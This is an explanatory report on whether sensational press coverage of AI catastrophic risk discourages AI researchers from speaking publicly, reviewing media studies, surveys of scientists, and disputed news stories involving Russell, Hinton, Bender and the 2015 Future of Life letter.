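# Does sensational media coverage deter researchers from speaking publicly about AI risk?

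## What is being claimed, and how could it be tested?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that advanced AI systems could one day cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of a very large disaster. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control. Researchers complain that newspapers and broadcasters like to illustrate the subject with the Terminator, the killer robot from the film series. Some researchers and safety advocates argue that such coverage deters scientists from discussing the subject publicly, so policymakers hear from an unrepresentative few.

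AI researchers have complained about sensational coverage in papers and interviews, but hardly anyone has measured whether it makes them speak less in public. The claim that it does appears in AI papers as a plausible guess.

The complaints are specific enough to take seriously. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on AI hype, cites researchers and developers who worry that their findings lose nuance and precision on the way to the press. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020) collected similar complaints in the neighboring field of human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computers. Researchers said that reporters presented correlations as causes or gave readers advice that the research did not support. After seeing articles explain how Instagram could help depressed readers, one researcher objected, "I never said that people who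 post this content are depressed."

Such complaints involve two separate faults. Sensational coverage makes a claim more dramatic than its source did, through the headline, the image, the wording or the choice of what to include, as when an accurate article runs under a picture of a Terminator. Misreporting attributes to a researcher something they did not say, or changes the meaning by leaving out a qualification, as when a sober article drops the "if" from a forecast. Either could make a scientist wary of journalists, and an editor cannot learn which one to fix from a survey that lumps them together.

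### The claim in AI writing

Critch and Krueger (2020) give an early and careful version of the claim that sensational coverage deters academics. It appears in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long report on how technical research might reduce the risk of human extinction. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and their preface lists four historical factors that might explain why. The fourth is that the idea first became popular as science fiction and that recent media reports leaned on "sensationalist fictional depictions, a deterrent for some academics." The sentence is about why academics wrote few technical papers on the subject and does not mention interviews. A researcher can avoid the subject and still talk to reporters about others, or publish on it every year and refuse all interviews.

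Critch and Krueger cite two short pieces for the science-fiction origin of the idea, but neither has data on deterrence. One, *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), is a *Science* interview with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Its abstract describes Russell as a researcher "now speaking up."

Later in the report they return to the problem, which they call "discourse impairment". People and institutions fail to assess existential risk from AI together because they have trouble talking about it. They describe four ways this could happen. Too many false alarms could discredit the topic, or it could become a badge of political affiliation. Researchers could stop sharing ideas for fear of spreading an information hazard, which is true information that could help someone cause harm. And the subject could remind people so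 strongly of films that they fail to take it seriously. Only the last has much to do with sensational media. On that point they quote the astronomer Martin Rees on how hard it may be, amid sensational science stories and end-of-the-world films, "to persuade the wide public" that real catastrophes could happen.

Rees was describing audiences that do not believe warnings of catastrophe, which is a different problem from scientists staying silent. The quotation comes from *Denial of Catastrophic Risks*, his 2013 editorial for *Science*, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge excerpts on its website. In it, Rees discusses catastrophes from technology in general and writes that the public worries about plane crashes and traces of carcinogens in food while neglecting far larger dangers.

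Critch and Krueger do not claim to have answered this question. They write that preventing discourse impairment calls for attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly to each other and to the public. They add that none of the 29 technical research directions in their report would help with this, but that social science might.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a blunter claim in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which catalogs objections to taking AI risk seriously. He regards most of these objections as mistakes. Under the label "Anti-Media Bias", he writes that because the media sensationalize AI safety, many AI researchers likely have "Terminator-aversion", meaning that they consciously or unconsciously equate any mention of AI risk with Hollywood pseudoscience. He offers no evidence for this. The effect he describes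 also differs from deterrence, because a researcher with Terminator-aversion has no worry to suppress and may be perfectly willing to say on television that the danger is nonsense. If Yampolskiy is right, the press could change what policymakers hear by changing what researchers believe, without making anyone less willing to speak.

Under "Keep it Quiet," the same catalog includes a rival motive. Yampolskiy describes people who would avoid public discussion of AI risk because it might cost the field its funding or lead to regulation. He adds an anecdote about some senior researchers who got in touch because they worried that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI might hurt future funding. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) finds that some researchers resent even the mention of long-term AI, for reasons that include fearmongering, slower adoption of the technology and another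 cycle of hype and disappointment. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records another explanation, that researchers censor themselves because the risks are unsettling. Any of these motives could keep researchers quiet without sensational media coverage, and so could employers' restrictions on what staff may say.

### From a headline to a hearing room

For sensational coverage to distort what policymakers hear, a whole series of things has to happen. Each step needs its own kind of evidence.

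| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A news report exaggerates or distorts a researcher's remark | A comparison of the article with the interview or paper behind it |
| The researcher, or a colleague, notices and minds | Interviews or surveys that ask about particular articles |
| Trust in journalists falls | The same people's trust before and after the article |
| Willingness to talk to journalists falls | Repeated surveys, with a comparison group that had no bad experience |
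| Fewer researchers speak, or different ones do | Records of who gave interviews, who refused, and who wrote for the public |
| Policymakers hear a different mix of views | Witness lists and consultation records, set beside a survey of the whole field |

There is a worked-out theory for the middle of this chain, though it isn't about AI. *Trust undone* (Marcinkowski, de Haas and Kohler, 2026) starts from the observation that scientists who talk to a reporter give up control over how the information is used. Doing so makes sense only if they expect the journalist to ask about a topic within their expertise, report the answer accurately, pick out the facts that matter, judge the work fairly, and leave the audience better informed. Poor coverage lowers these expectations, which gives scientists less reason to take the risk.

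To test the theory, researchers surveyed 4,089 scientists at German institutions in the spring of 2023 about coverage of the Covid-19 pandemic. The scientists were surveyed only once, so the results cannot show which came first, distrust of journalists or reluctance to speak to them. Scientists may avoid journalists because they distrust them, but those who never liked giving interviews may also find it comfortable to think badly of journalists.

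What people tell a survey can also differ from what they do. Willingness to engage means a stated readiness to talk to journalists. Marcinkowski and colleagues measured it by asking respondents how willing they currently were and how likely they were to speak in the mass media if the chance arose. They recommend checking such answers against verified records of interviews and opinion pieces, and following the same scientists over time. The check matters a good deal for AI researchers, since someone who reports reluctance in a questionnaire may still agree to talk when a reporter calls about a subject they think important.

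The last step, distortion of what policymakers hear, follows from the others only if coverage deters some kinds of researcher more than others. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom are worried about catastrophic risk, and one in ten of each group speaks publicly. Policymakers then hear 30 worried researchers and 70 unworried ones. If bad coverage silences half the speakers in each group, policymakers hear 15 and 35, and the worried share stays at 30 percent. If it silences half the worried speakers and none of the others, they hear 15 and 70, and the worried share falls to about 18 percent.

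A lopsided set of voices can also arise without deterrence. Researchers who choose to speak may differ from those who do not (self-selection); confident people, for instance, may enjoy an audience. Journalists may also quote researchers who differ from those they pass over (journalistic selection). Legislatures can call their own witnesses, and a scientist who no longer talks to reporters may still agree to testify.

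### Silence and caution

Researchers are deterred if they speak less, or not at all, because of how they expect the media to treat them. Researchers who keep speaking but choose their words more carefully, or set conditions, are being cautious. Russell, for example, refuses an interview until the outlet agrees not to put a Terminator on it, Danny Fortson reports in a profile for *The Times*. After getting that promise, Russell gave Fortson the interview and warned of machines far more powerful than their makers. Fortson admits that a recent review of Russell's book had still carried a Terminator robot, so Russell kept talking despite a direct grievance. However, Russell is famous enough to bargain with editors, while a doctoral student may only be able to accept or decline an interview.

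Scientific reticence, a tendency to understate alarming findings for fear of seeming alarmist, is also a form of caution. It is harder to spot than silence because the scientist still appears in print.

A study from medicine shows how to distinguish these responses. In 2003 some members of the US Congress attacked research grants from the National Institutes of Health, most of them for work on sexual behavior, and a list naming 157 researchers reached the agency. The agency defended every grant, and nobody lost funding. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and then surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied. About half said they now removed "red flag" words from grant applications. About a quarter had gone further, with 7 percent reframing their studies to make them less sensitive and 17 percent dropping studies or not renewing them. Four people made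 major career changes. About a tenth said the affair had strengthened their commitment, although they too had begun to censor themselves.

The threat in that case came from politicians with influence over money, so the percentages are not evidence about AI and the press. The method would still work well for studying AI researchers. A survey that asked only whether the controversy had changed anything would have grouped the researcher who deleted a word with the one who left academia.

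Kempner also acknowledges the limits of this kind of study. Respondents were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and much else had happened in their careers since. Three people declined to take part because they feared a subpoena, while eight were eager to talk, so the sample may have been biased in both directions. Researchers had removed revealing words from their grant titles, which made it hard to check their accounts against the public grants database. This problem would be worse in a study of AI researchers, because an opinion piece that nobody wrote leaves no record.

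### How coverage might reach a researcher

In the simplest mechanism, a reporter distorts what a scientist said, and the scientist declines the next interview. This mechanism can affect only people who have already dealt with the press, and it is the easiest to study because the article and the person are both known.

Marcinkowski and colleagues assume that academics swap stories about journalists and form expectations from the news they read, so one notorious article could discourage a whole department. Good experiences can spread in the same way. Any survey should therefore include researchers who have never given an interview, with questions about what they have heard as well as what has happened to them.

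Fear of their peers' disapproval can deter researchers from speaking publicly even when the journalist does a good job. Scientists may look down on colleagues who comment outside their own fields, and catastrophic risk lies outside the field of most people who build AI systems. Yampolskiy stresses that they are usually specialists in areas such as computer vision. Suspicion of publicity is older than the debate about AI. In a Royal Society survey of scientists and engineers, reported by Times Higher Education, a fifth agreed that colleagues think less of those who engage with the public, while 64 percent said the need to spend time on research kept them from doing more of it. The belief that popularizers are weak scientists, called the "Sagan effect" after the astronomer Carl Sagan, can make junior researchers nervous even if it is false. *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement*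 points out that Sagan averaged a journal article a month, and cites evidence that academics who engage with the public have stronger publication records than those who do not.

Something similar may happen in AI. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that people treated existential risk as the dominant view in public debate, while machine-learning researchers at a major conference treated it as a fringe topic. According to Hooker, the few who raised it there said they felt marginalized. This is one person's secondhand account, and it does not show that press coverage was the cause, since these researchers' colleagues may simply have disagreed with them.

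A survey could test whether sensational coverage changes what researchers think of a speaker by describing the same statement about extinction risk to two groups, as part of a conference talk for one and under a lurid headline for the other, and asking each group's opinion of the speaker. A survey could also ask researchers what they hold back themselves. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* offers a useful precedent because it measured professors' self-censorship separately for each of a series of controversial conclusions, which is more informative than asking whether they self-censor in general.

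### The opposite hypothesis

Coverage might also encourage researchers to speak publicly. Frequent coverage can make a subject seem like one that serious people may comment on. *Perceived behavioral control as a moderator*, a study of scientists' willingness to engage the public, argues that scientists who expect media attention to bring them recognition, resources or promotion have a motive to seek more of it. Even dramatic coverage could lead experts to speak out if it provokes them into correcting it.

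In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter fits both accounts. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with experts who signed it, credits the letter with starting a mainstream conversation about AI but also criticizes the media for presenting the technology as dystopian and anti-human. The signatories signed a public warning despite such coverage. But researchers deterred by the coverage would not have signed, so the interviews would have missed them. Many of those who did sign were worried mainly about present-day problems and did not share the letter's emphasis on existential risk.

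Both hypotheses could be true for different people. Publicity might embolden professors with secure jobs and silence their students, in which case an increase in the number of researchers speaking publicly would prove little about deterrence. The increase also wouldn't prove that coverage had encouraged anyone, because advances in AI lead to both more coverage and more concern among researchers.

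A convincing test would follow researchers for several years. It would compare those whose interviews ran under sensational headlines with similar colleagues whose interviews ran under sober ones, and record who accepted the next interview request. The first group should refuse more often if sensational coverage deters researchers from speaking, and less often if it encourages them. Journalists would have to cooperate, since they are often the only people who know who turned them down.

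## How often is AI risk reported sensationally, and who exaggerates?

Sensational coverage can keep researchers quiet only if there is enough of it for them to notice. Examples are easy to find, but few can be checked against what the researcher said. Four disputes are documented well enough to attempt this check, and journalists exaggerated a danger in only one of them.

### Four disputed reports

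In January 2015, soon after a closed conference in Puerto Rico, leading AI researchers signed a mildly worded open letter from the Future of Life Institute, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories called the potential benefits of AI huge, recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial," and mentioned danger only as "potential pitfalls" to avoid. A longer attached document listed research topics, including the possible loss of control over very capable systems.

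Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, quoted the letter accurately but made its signatories sound more dramatic than they were, telling readers of the technology site CNET that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was still decades away. The BBC News headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, misreported the signatories, who had asked for more research. The story itself was a fairly sober account of unemployment and the control of infrastructure, but it included Stephen Hawking's warning from the previous month that AI could "spell the end of the human race." Hawking had said this and had signed the letter, but reporting the two facts together made the letter look like a warning of extinction.

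Other outlets reported AI risk without sensationalism. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), for example, listed autonomous weapons, legal liability and loss of control as subjects the signatories wanted studied.

Within days, Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, complained to Popular Science about the coverage. He said in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the letter was partly an attempt to calm the hysteria, and that the popular press always went for the extreme angle of AI taking over. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had concentrated on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped to write the letter. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for research grants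 that the institute would administer, and spoke of outcomes from which civilization might not recover. Popular Science had to correct its article, and the writer admitted to having underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. In trying to expose scaremongering, the writer had understated the signatories' concerns.

In the essay *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015), the physicist who led the institute, protested that within a day the media had called the letter "apocalyptic." The institute itself seems to have been less troubled. In *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, on the institute's website, Galef (2015) offered the CNET and BBC stories as samples of the coverage, without comment.

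The second dispute began with an interview that Stuart Russell gave to *Quanta Magazine*. The writer Adam Elkus used it in an April 2016 *Slate* essay on teaching human values to machines, arguing that Russell had concentrated on the technical problem and neglected the question of which humans should decide what those values are. Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, a reply for the Future of Life Institute, accused Elkus of using snippets out of context and inventing a position for Russell. Conn cited a talk at the physics laboratory CERN three months earlier, in which Russell had listed differences in values between individuals and cultures as an obvious difficulty. The talk shows that Russell had thought about the problem, but it does not show that Elkus misread the interview. Elkus had accused Russell of being naive, and the dispute was not about exaggerated danger.

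Two days later, *Slate* published an interview with Russell by a different writer, which Conn thought reasonable. Russell may have given it before the essay appeared, so his later interviews, including the one in which he made *The Times* promise not to use a Terminator, are better evidence that he did not stop speaking to the press.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and explained why to *The New York Times*. According to Fortune's (2023) summary of the interview, he said that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI and that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology. The day the article came out, Hinton objected on Twitter that its reporter, Cade Metz, had implied that he left in order to criticize Google. He wrote that he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" (reprinted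 in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, 2023). The *Times* had printed his praise for the company, so the dispute was over what the article implied about his motive. The next day, DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) used Hinton's version. He went on to give many more interviews about the dangers of AI.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a well-known critic of AI hype, has the clearest complaint of the four. In May 2024 she spoke to a BBC reporter about using chatbots to invent recipes. The resulting article, which she excerpts in *Correcting the Record* (Bender, 2024), said she conceded that "more sophisticated AI" might help in the future, and quoted her as saying that one needs "a well-defined research question [to give the AI]." The words in square brackets were not hers. She had meant the question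 a scientist designing a recipe program would be trying to answer, and she says she would never speak of giving an AI a research question. The insertion made her sound more impressed by the technology than she was. Bender told journalists that she would keep talking to them, but would correct them publicly and loudly if they misrepresented what she said.

Everyone in these disputes kept speaking publicly, but that is weak evidence against deterrence. The disputes became known because someone objected in public, and a researcher who responds to a bad article by quietly avoiding reporters is unlikely to complain publicly first. These researchers also had unusual ways to respond, such as an institute with a website or a large Twitter following. At most, the cases show that one bad article does not always silence a prominent person.

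### How much of the coverage is alarming

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, newspapers wrote about AI mostly as a useful technology with some problems. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent. The most common complaint, found in over half of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

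Those are three of the most careful newspapers in the United States. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers a wider range of newspapers, with 1,588 articles from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States between November 2020 and November 2022. Four of its eight newspapers were tabloids, including *The Sun* and *BILD*, but it does not report the tabloids' results separately. Progress was the most common theme, accounting for 35.5 percent of the coded interpretations of AI, and most of these were favorable.

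News coverage of AI became more negative after ChatGPT's launch. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after the launch. They used software to find sentences about AI that involved danger, crime, deception or warnings. The share of articles with at least one such sentence rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

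That is a modest change in proportion, but the average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. Multiplying the shares by these averages gives roughly 50 articles a month with danger language before the launch and 377 after it. A regular reader of these sites would have seen more than seven times as many, and could easily have concluded that the press had become obsessed with the risks. The true increase may be smaller, because the articles came from Google searches, which may favor recent pages.

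Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. The readers judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 and 31 percent of the earlier sentences, and in 64 and 67.5 percent of the later ones. The software had already picked out these sentences for mentioning danger, so the percentages do not mean that two-thirds of AI coverage was alarming. Much of the increase came from specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating on school exams. Sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI are the closest in these data to the doom-laden coverage that researchers complain about. Their share also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's.

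The increase does not seem to have continued. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, analyzed 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023, expecting them to become more negative. The overall tone stayed level, and the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell slightly. This is compatible with the increase on the English-language sites, since the Dutch study began after ChatGPT's launch and would have missed a jump at the end of 2022. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025 and found surges in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024. Ryazanov and colleagues stopped collecting data at the end of May 2023, during one of these surges, so their later period may not be typical of what followed.

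More recent work does not suggest that alarm dominates AI coverage. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47 percent of 498 Danish articles on AI in companies as positive and 32 percent as neutral. Business news is likely to be the most positive coverage, so these figures provide little evidence of how the Danish press treats catastrophic risk. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that journalists in all three countries compared AI to nuclear weapons, but that the more persistent theme was that AI would inevitably change everything, for better or worse. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared six countries and found that their media prioritized different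 risks, and that left- and right-leaning American outlets described the risks in politicized language.

All these studies measure tone or subject matter. None compares an article with the interview or paper behind it, so none can show how much of the coverage was sensational. Such a study counts a calm, accurate report of a scientist's warning about extinction as alarming, and a breathless report of a minor medical advance as positive. Even tone is hard to measure. When Zai and colleagues also analyzed their newspaper coverage with software, it found mostly negative versions of the progress theme where their human coders had found mostly favorable ones. They attributed the difference to the software's poor handling of context.

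Text analysis also misses pictures, which researchers complain about most. Ryazanov and colleagues left them out, so an accurate article with a Terminator at the top would look harmless in their data. In *Why Terminator*, a 2019 BBC News feature, several AI researchers objected to illustrating AI stories this way. The BBC used a Terminator picture for the feature itself and asked readers whether they would have clicked on it otherwise. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge said he assumed such stories were clickbait, and Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, said she skipped over them like adverts. Both sound more bored than intimidated, and both were willing to say so to the BBC.

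### The case that promotion is the bigger problem

Some media scholars think the main fault of AI coverage is uncritical reporting of industry claims rather than alarm about killer robots. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, argued this in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He acknowledged that technologists feel persecuted. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, had called AI coverage "sensationalised crap," and computer scientists told Nielsen privately that it was relentlessly negative. Nielsen agreed that articles about killer robots exist, but argued that most coverage follows the industry's lead and often takes its claims at face value. In a 2018 study at his institute, nearly 60 percent of British articles on AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A review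 of 30 studies of AI news by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found that coverage judged AI largely positively and emphasized economics.

There is good evidence that AI coverage has been more favorable than researchers believe, at least before ChatGPT. Favorable coverage can still discuss risks. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, cites research by Dennis Nguyen which found that 47 percent of articles centered on AI explicitly addressed risks. Nielsen noted that most of his evidence came from before the boom in generative AI, and that British headlines since then had swung between great promise and imminent danger.

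His argument is weaker as an answer to the claim about deterrence. Most articles about AI are about products, but a researcher who studies catastrophic risk cares about how the press treats that risk. If a newspaper ran 95 cheerful stories about new software and five lurid ones about extinction, every story on the researcher's subject would be lurid. Nobody seems to have sampled articles about catastrophic risk from AI and counted how many exaggerated what their sources had said. That count would test the premise much better than any survey of AI news as a whole.

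Uncritical coverage is also a different fault from sensational coverage. A reporter who accurately repeats a company's exaggerated claim has been too trusting, but the exaggeration came from the company.

### Where exaggeration starts

Health researchers have studied exaggeration closely. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 resulting news stories, with the journal articles they described. The researchers counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it claimed more than the journal article did.

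| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell research presented as being about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these rates, about seven in ten of the news stories that exaggerated a causal claim were based on press releases that had already exaggerated it, so most of this exaggeration did not start with journalists. It also did not clearly help universities get coverage. Newspapers picked up 57 percent of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

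The study could not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because a scientist who exaggerates a result to the press office may also exaggerate it to a reporter. But the link has held up for causal claims. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* describes similar findings for press releases from leading journals and Dutch universities. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that the result for advice did not replicate, probably because advice can legitimately change with the audience.

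Bratton and colleagues also checked whether press officers had changed their habits. In the first half of 2014, before the original study came out, 28 percent of releases on correlational research overstated causation, compared with 13 percent in the first half of 2015. They warn that 2014 may have been a bad year, since a similar analysis of the 2011 releases gave 19 percent. They also found causal claims in about 40 percent of the journal articles based on correlational data. In those cases, the scientists had overstated causation in a peer-reviewed paper before any press officer or reporter was involved.

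This gives scientists some control over the coverage they fear. *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research* (Fuoco, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2023) describes fear of inaccurate or overhyped coverage as a common reason scientists avoid publicity, but gives no figures. It advises scientists to help write an accurate press release rather than go without one. That is sensible for a new study of chemicals in drinking water, but it would not have helped much in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published a restrained letter and CNET and the BBC reported it dramatically.

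No one appears to have repeated the press-release study with AI companies' announcements. The closest substitute comes from Vicsek and colleagues, who recorded whether the people quoted in each article had a stake in the product discussed. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71 percent emphasized benefits, compared with 46 percent of those that also quoted other people and 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The grandest claims in the sample tended to take up one or two sentences and to be connected with industry figures developing the product.

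This pattern fits Nielsen's view that companies supply much of the enthusiasm. The causation could also run the other way, because a journalist who has decided to write a critical article will look for critics. Journalists also influenced the tone directly. About a fifth of the articles that quoted only interested parties still emphasized drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticisms.

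Academics may also contribute to the extremes. Zai and colleagues found that the most dramatic interpretations of AI, as salvation or catastrophe, tended to appear in articles where scientists spoke. They put both in a single category, so it is unclear which the scientists were predicting.

A proper test for AI would need a baseline as good as the journal articles in the health study. Companies often write both the technical report on a new model and the announcement that promotes it, so comparing the two would miss any exaggeration they share. Independent evaluations of the same model would be a better baseline. Warnings of catastrophe are harder to check because a future disaster can't be measured. A study of that coverage would have to compare each article with the full interview, and reporters would have to agree to share their recordings.

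## What do AI researchers say about dealing with the press?

AI researchers complain openly about how the press covers their field, and some say that public expectations affect how they talk about their work. No interview study with them reports refusal to speak to journalists as a main finding, but hardly any interviewers asked about it, so this is limited evidence that such refusals are rare.

Researchers complain mainly about hype, which exaggerates what AI can do, and doom stories, which predict that it will ruin or kill us. A researcher tired of hype has no obvious reason to keep quiet about danger and may even want to say more about it, but one tired of doom stories may hesitate to add another. Many interviewees objected to both, and published summaries of the interviews do not always show which bothered them more.

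### Complaints about hype

The largest study began in 2022, when John Gallagher, an English professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, started asking machine-learning researchers what they found hard about communicating their work. Over two years he recorded nearly 100 hours of interviews, mostly with people who had PhDs and taught or studied AI at universities. According to a 2024 summary from the University of Notre Dame, whose technology ethics lab funded the project, the researchers often faced misconceptions, and news coverage amplified both inflated expectations and unrealistic fears. The summary also attributes much of the public's misunderstanding to a "Hollywood effect" from movies like *The Terminator*.

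For *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning*, Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 108 people and described three difficulties: hype, explaining technical knowledge, and pressure to publish. "Hype" seems to include unrealistic fears, so we can't tell from the label how many interviewees were worried about doom stories in particular. Pressure to publish could keep researchers out of the newspapers even if press coverage were not sensational. Interviewees described moving from one conference deadline to the next, which would leave little time for reporters.

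For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2019 about how they understood AI, what they thought of the promises made for it, and how they raised money. They said hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted exaggerating a little to win over funders. A specialist in construction engineering said reviewers would now reject a proposal to use "traditional machine learning" because it did not promise AI.

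Researchers can therefore resent exaggerated coverage and still benefit from it, so their complaints about hype are poor evidence that it deters them from speaking publicly. Gallagher also treats hype as coming from both inside and outside the field in *AI Through the Experts' Eyes*, a book based on his interviews.

Researchers who apply AI to public health complained more specifically about the news. For a pilot study, *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick (2021) interviewed 18 of them at British and Canadian universities about how they saw the AI systems they used and how that compared with the media's portrayal. The interviewees were concerned about what they considered sensationalist reporting. Samuel and colleagues then looked at a small set of British and Canadian news articles about AI in health and found that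 the coverage matched the complaint. Few other studies have checked researchers' complaints against the news.

### Complaints about doom stories

Doom stories annoyed some researchers because they thought the stories were false. Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars online in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). They asked which stories about AI were common, how accurate they were, who told them, and which were missing. One scientist said the ideas that AI threatens jobs and human existence were both "very annoying if you work in the field." The scientist argued that AI systems could do only narrow tasks and could not replace people, a claim that was easier to make in 2020 than it is now.

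Almost all participants described superintelligence as better suited to fiction than to reality, though they disagreed about how likely it was. Their annoyance is closer to what Yampolskiy calls "Terminator-aversion" than to deterrence.

Other participants were less dismissive, but they worried about what the doom stories left out. A humanities scholar said that the vivid thought experiments in books by Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made superintelligence easy to talk about, but did not show that it was the greatest risk. Participants also disliked cheerful stories in which AI solved climate change or the pandemic. They blamed technology companies and science-fiction writers, as well as the media, for both extremes.

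Similar complaints came up at four workshops that the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge between May 2017 and May 2018. The more than 150 participants included literary scholars, historians, journalists and politicians as well as AI researchers. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) reports their general conclusions without counting who held which view. It says that many British news outlets used the Terminator to illustrate discussions of AI safety.

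The workshops treated false hopes and false fears as separate problems. False hopes, fed in part by overpromising developers, could inflate a bubble and damage public confidence when it burst. False fears could distract people from present-day problems or lead to excessive regulation. The report does not list scientists falling silent among the harms. Some participants saw a benefit in frightening stories, because they thought fear of nuclear disaster had helped make nuclear engineers take safety seriously.

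The most detailed account of how a bad story can harm researchers concerns a supermarket robot rather than catastrophic risk. A team at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot, to help customers in a local supermarket. The robot could not hold a conversation over the background noise, and many customers found it unsettling. After a week, the owners asked the university to take it back. On January 21, 2018, the *Herald Scotland* published what Galanos considers a balanced report. By the following afternoon, *The Mirror*, *The Times* and *The Telegraph* had all reported that the shop had fired or sacked the robot.

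Two researchers at the university separately told Galanos about the episode. The experimenters thought the failed trial had taught them a lot about improving the robot, but its manufacturer complained about the bad publicity. A complaint like that could make researchers wary of reporters even if they didn't resent the journalists, and a survey about trust in the press would not detect that wariness. Galanos does not say that anyone involved stopped giving interviews.

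### Speaking differently

The health researchers whom Samuel and colleagues interviewed wanted people to see AI as an ordinary research tool, uncertain and rather unexciting. Samuel and colleagues call this "epistemic modesty," a term from earlier work by Pickersgill. This caution differs from scientific reticence because the researchers were playing down a tool's promise, not an alarming finding. They could not always maintain it, because some audiences for their research were less interested in hearing about uncertainty. Those audiences seem to have pushed the researchers toward bolder claims rather than silence.

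One social scientist in the study by Chubb and colleagues seemed to adjust knowingly to the audience. This participant said that positive stories about AI exaggerated the positives, then added, laughing, that "depending who I'm talking to" the negative ones exaggerated too. The same person recommended nuance over categorical claims about AI's benefits. The remark was a joke and can't support much, but it is a good example of someone changing emphasis without going silent.

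Gallagher and colleagues link hype and the other pressures on their interviewees to several habits, including making videos and posting on social media. These let researchers reach the public without a reporter. Some may be using them to avoid journalists, and others to reach more people than an interview would. Researchers who avoid journalists are no longer sources for the press, but they are still speaking publicly, and policymakers can still listen to them.

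Researchers who want to speak to journalists more carefully have little to guide them. In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) found very little published advice for specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots. Most guides to research communication are for scientists in general. Wilson, who works at Pennsylvania State University and has given interviews about AI, wrote the paper to help fill this gap. It makes recommendations and does not measure how researchers behave.

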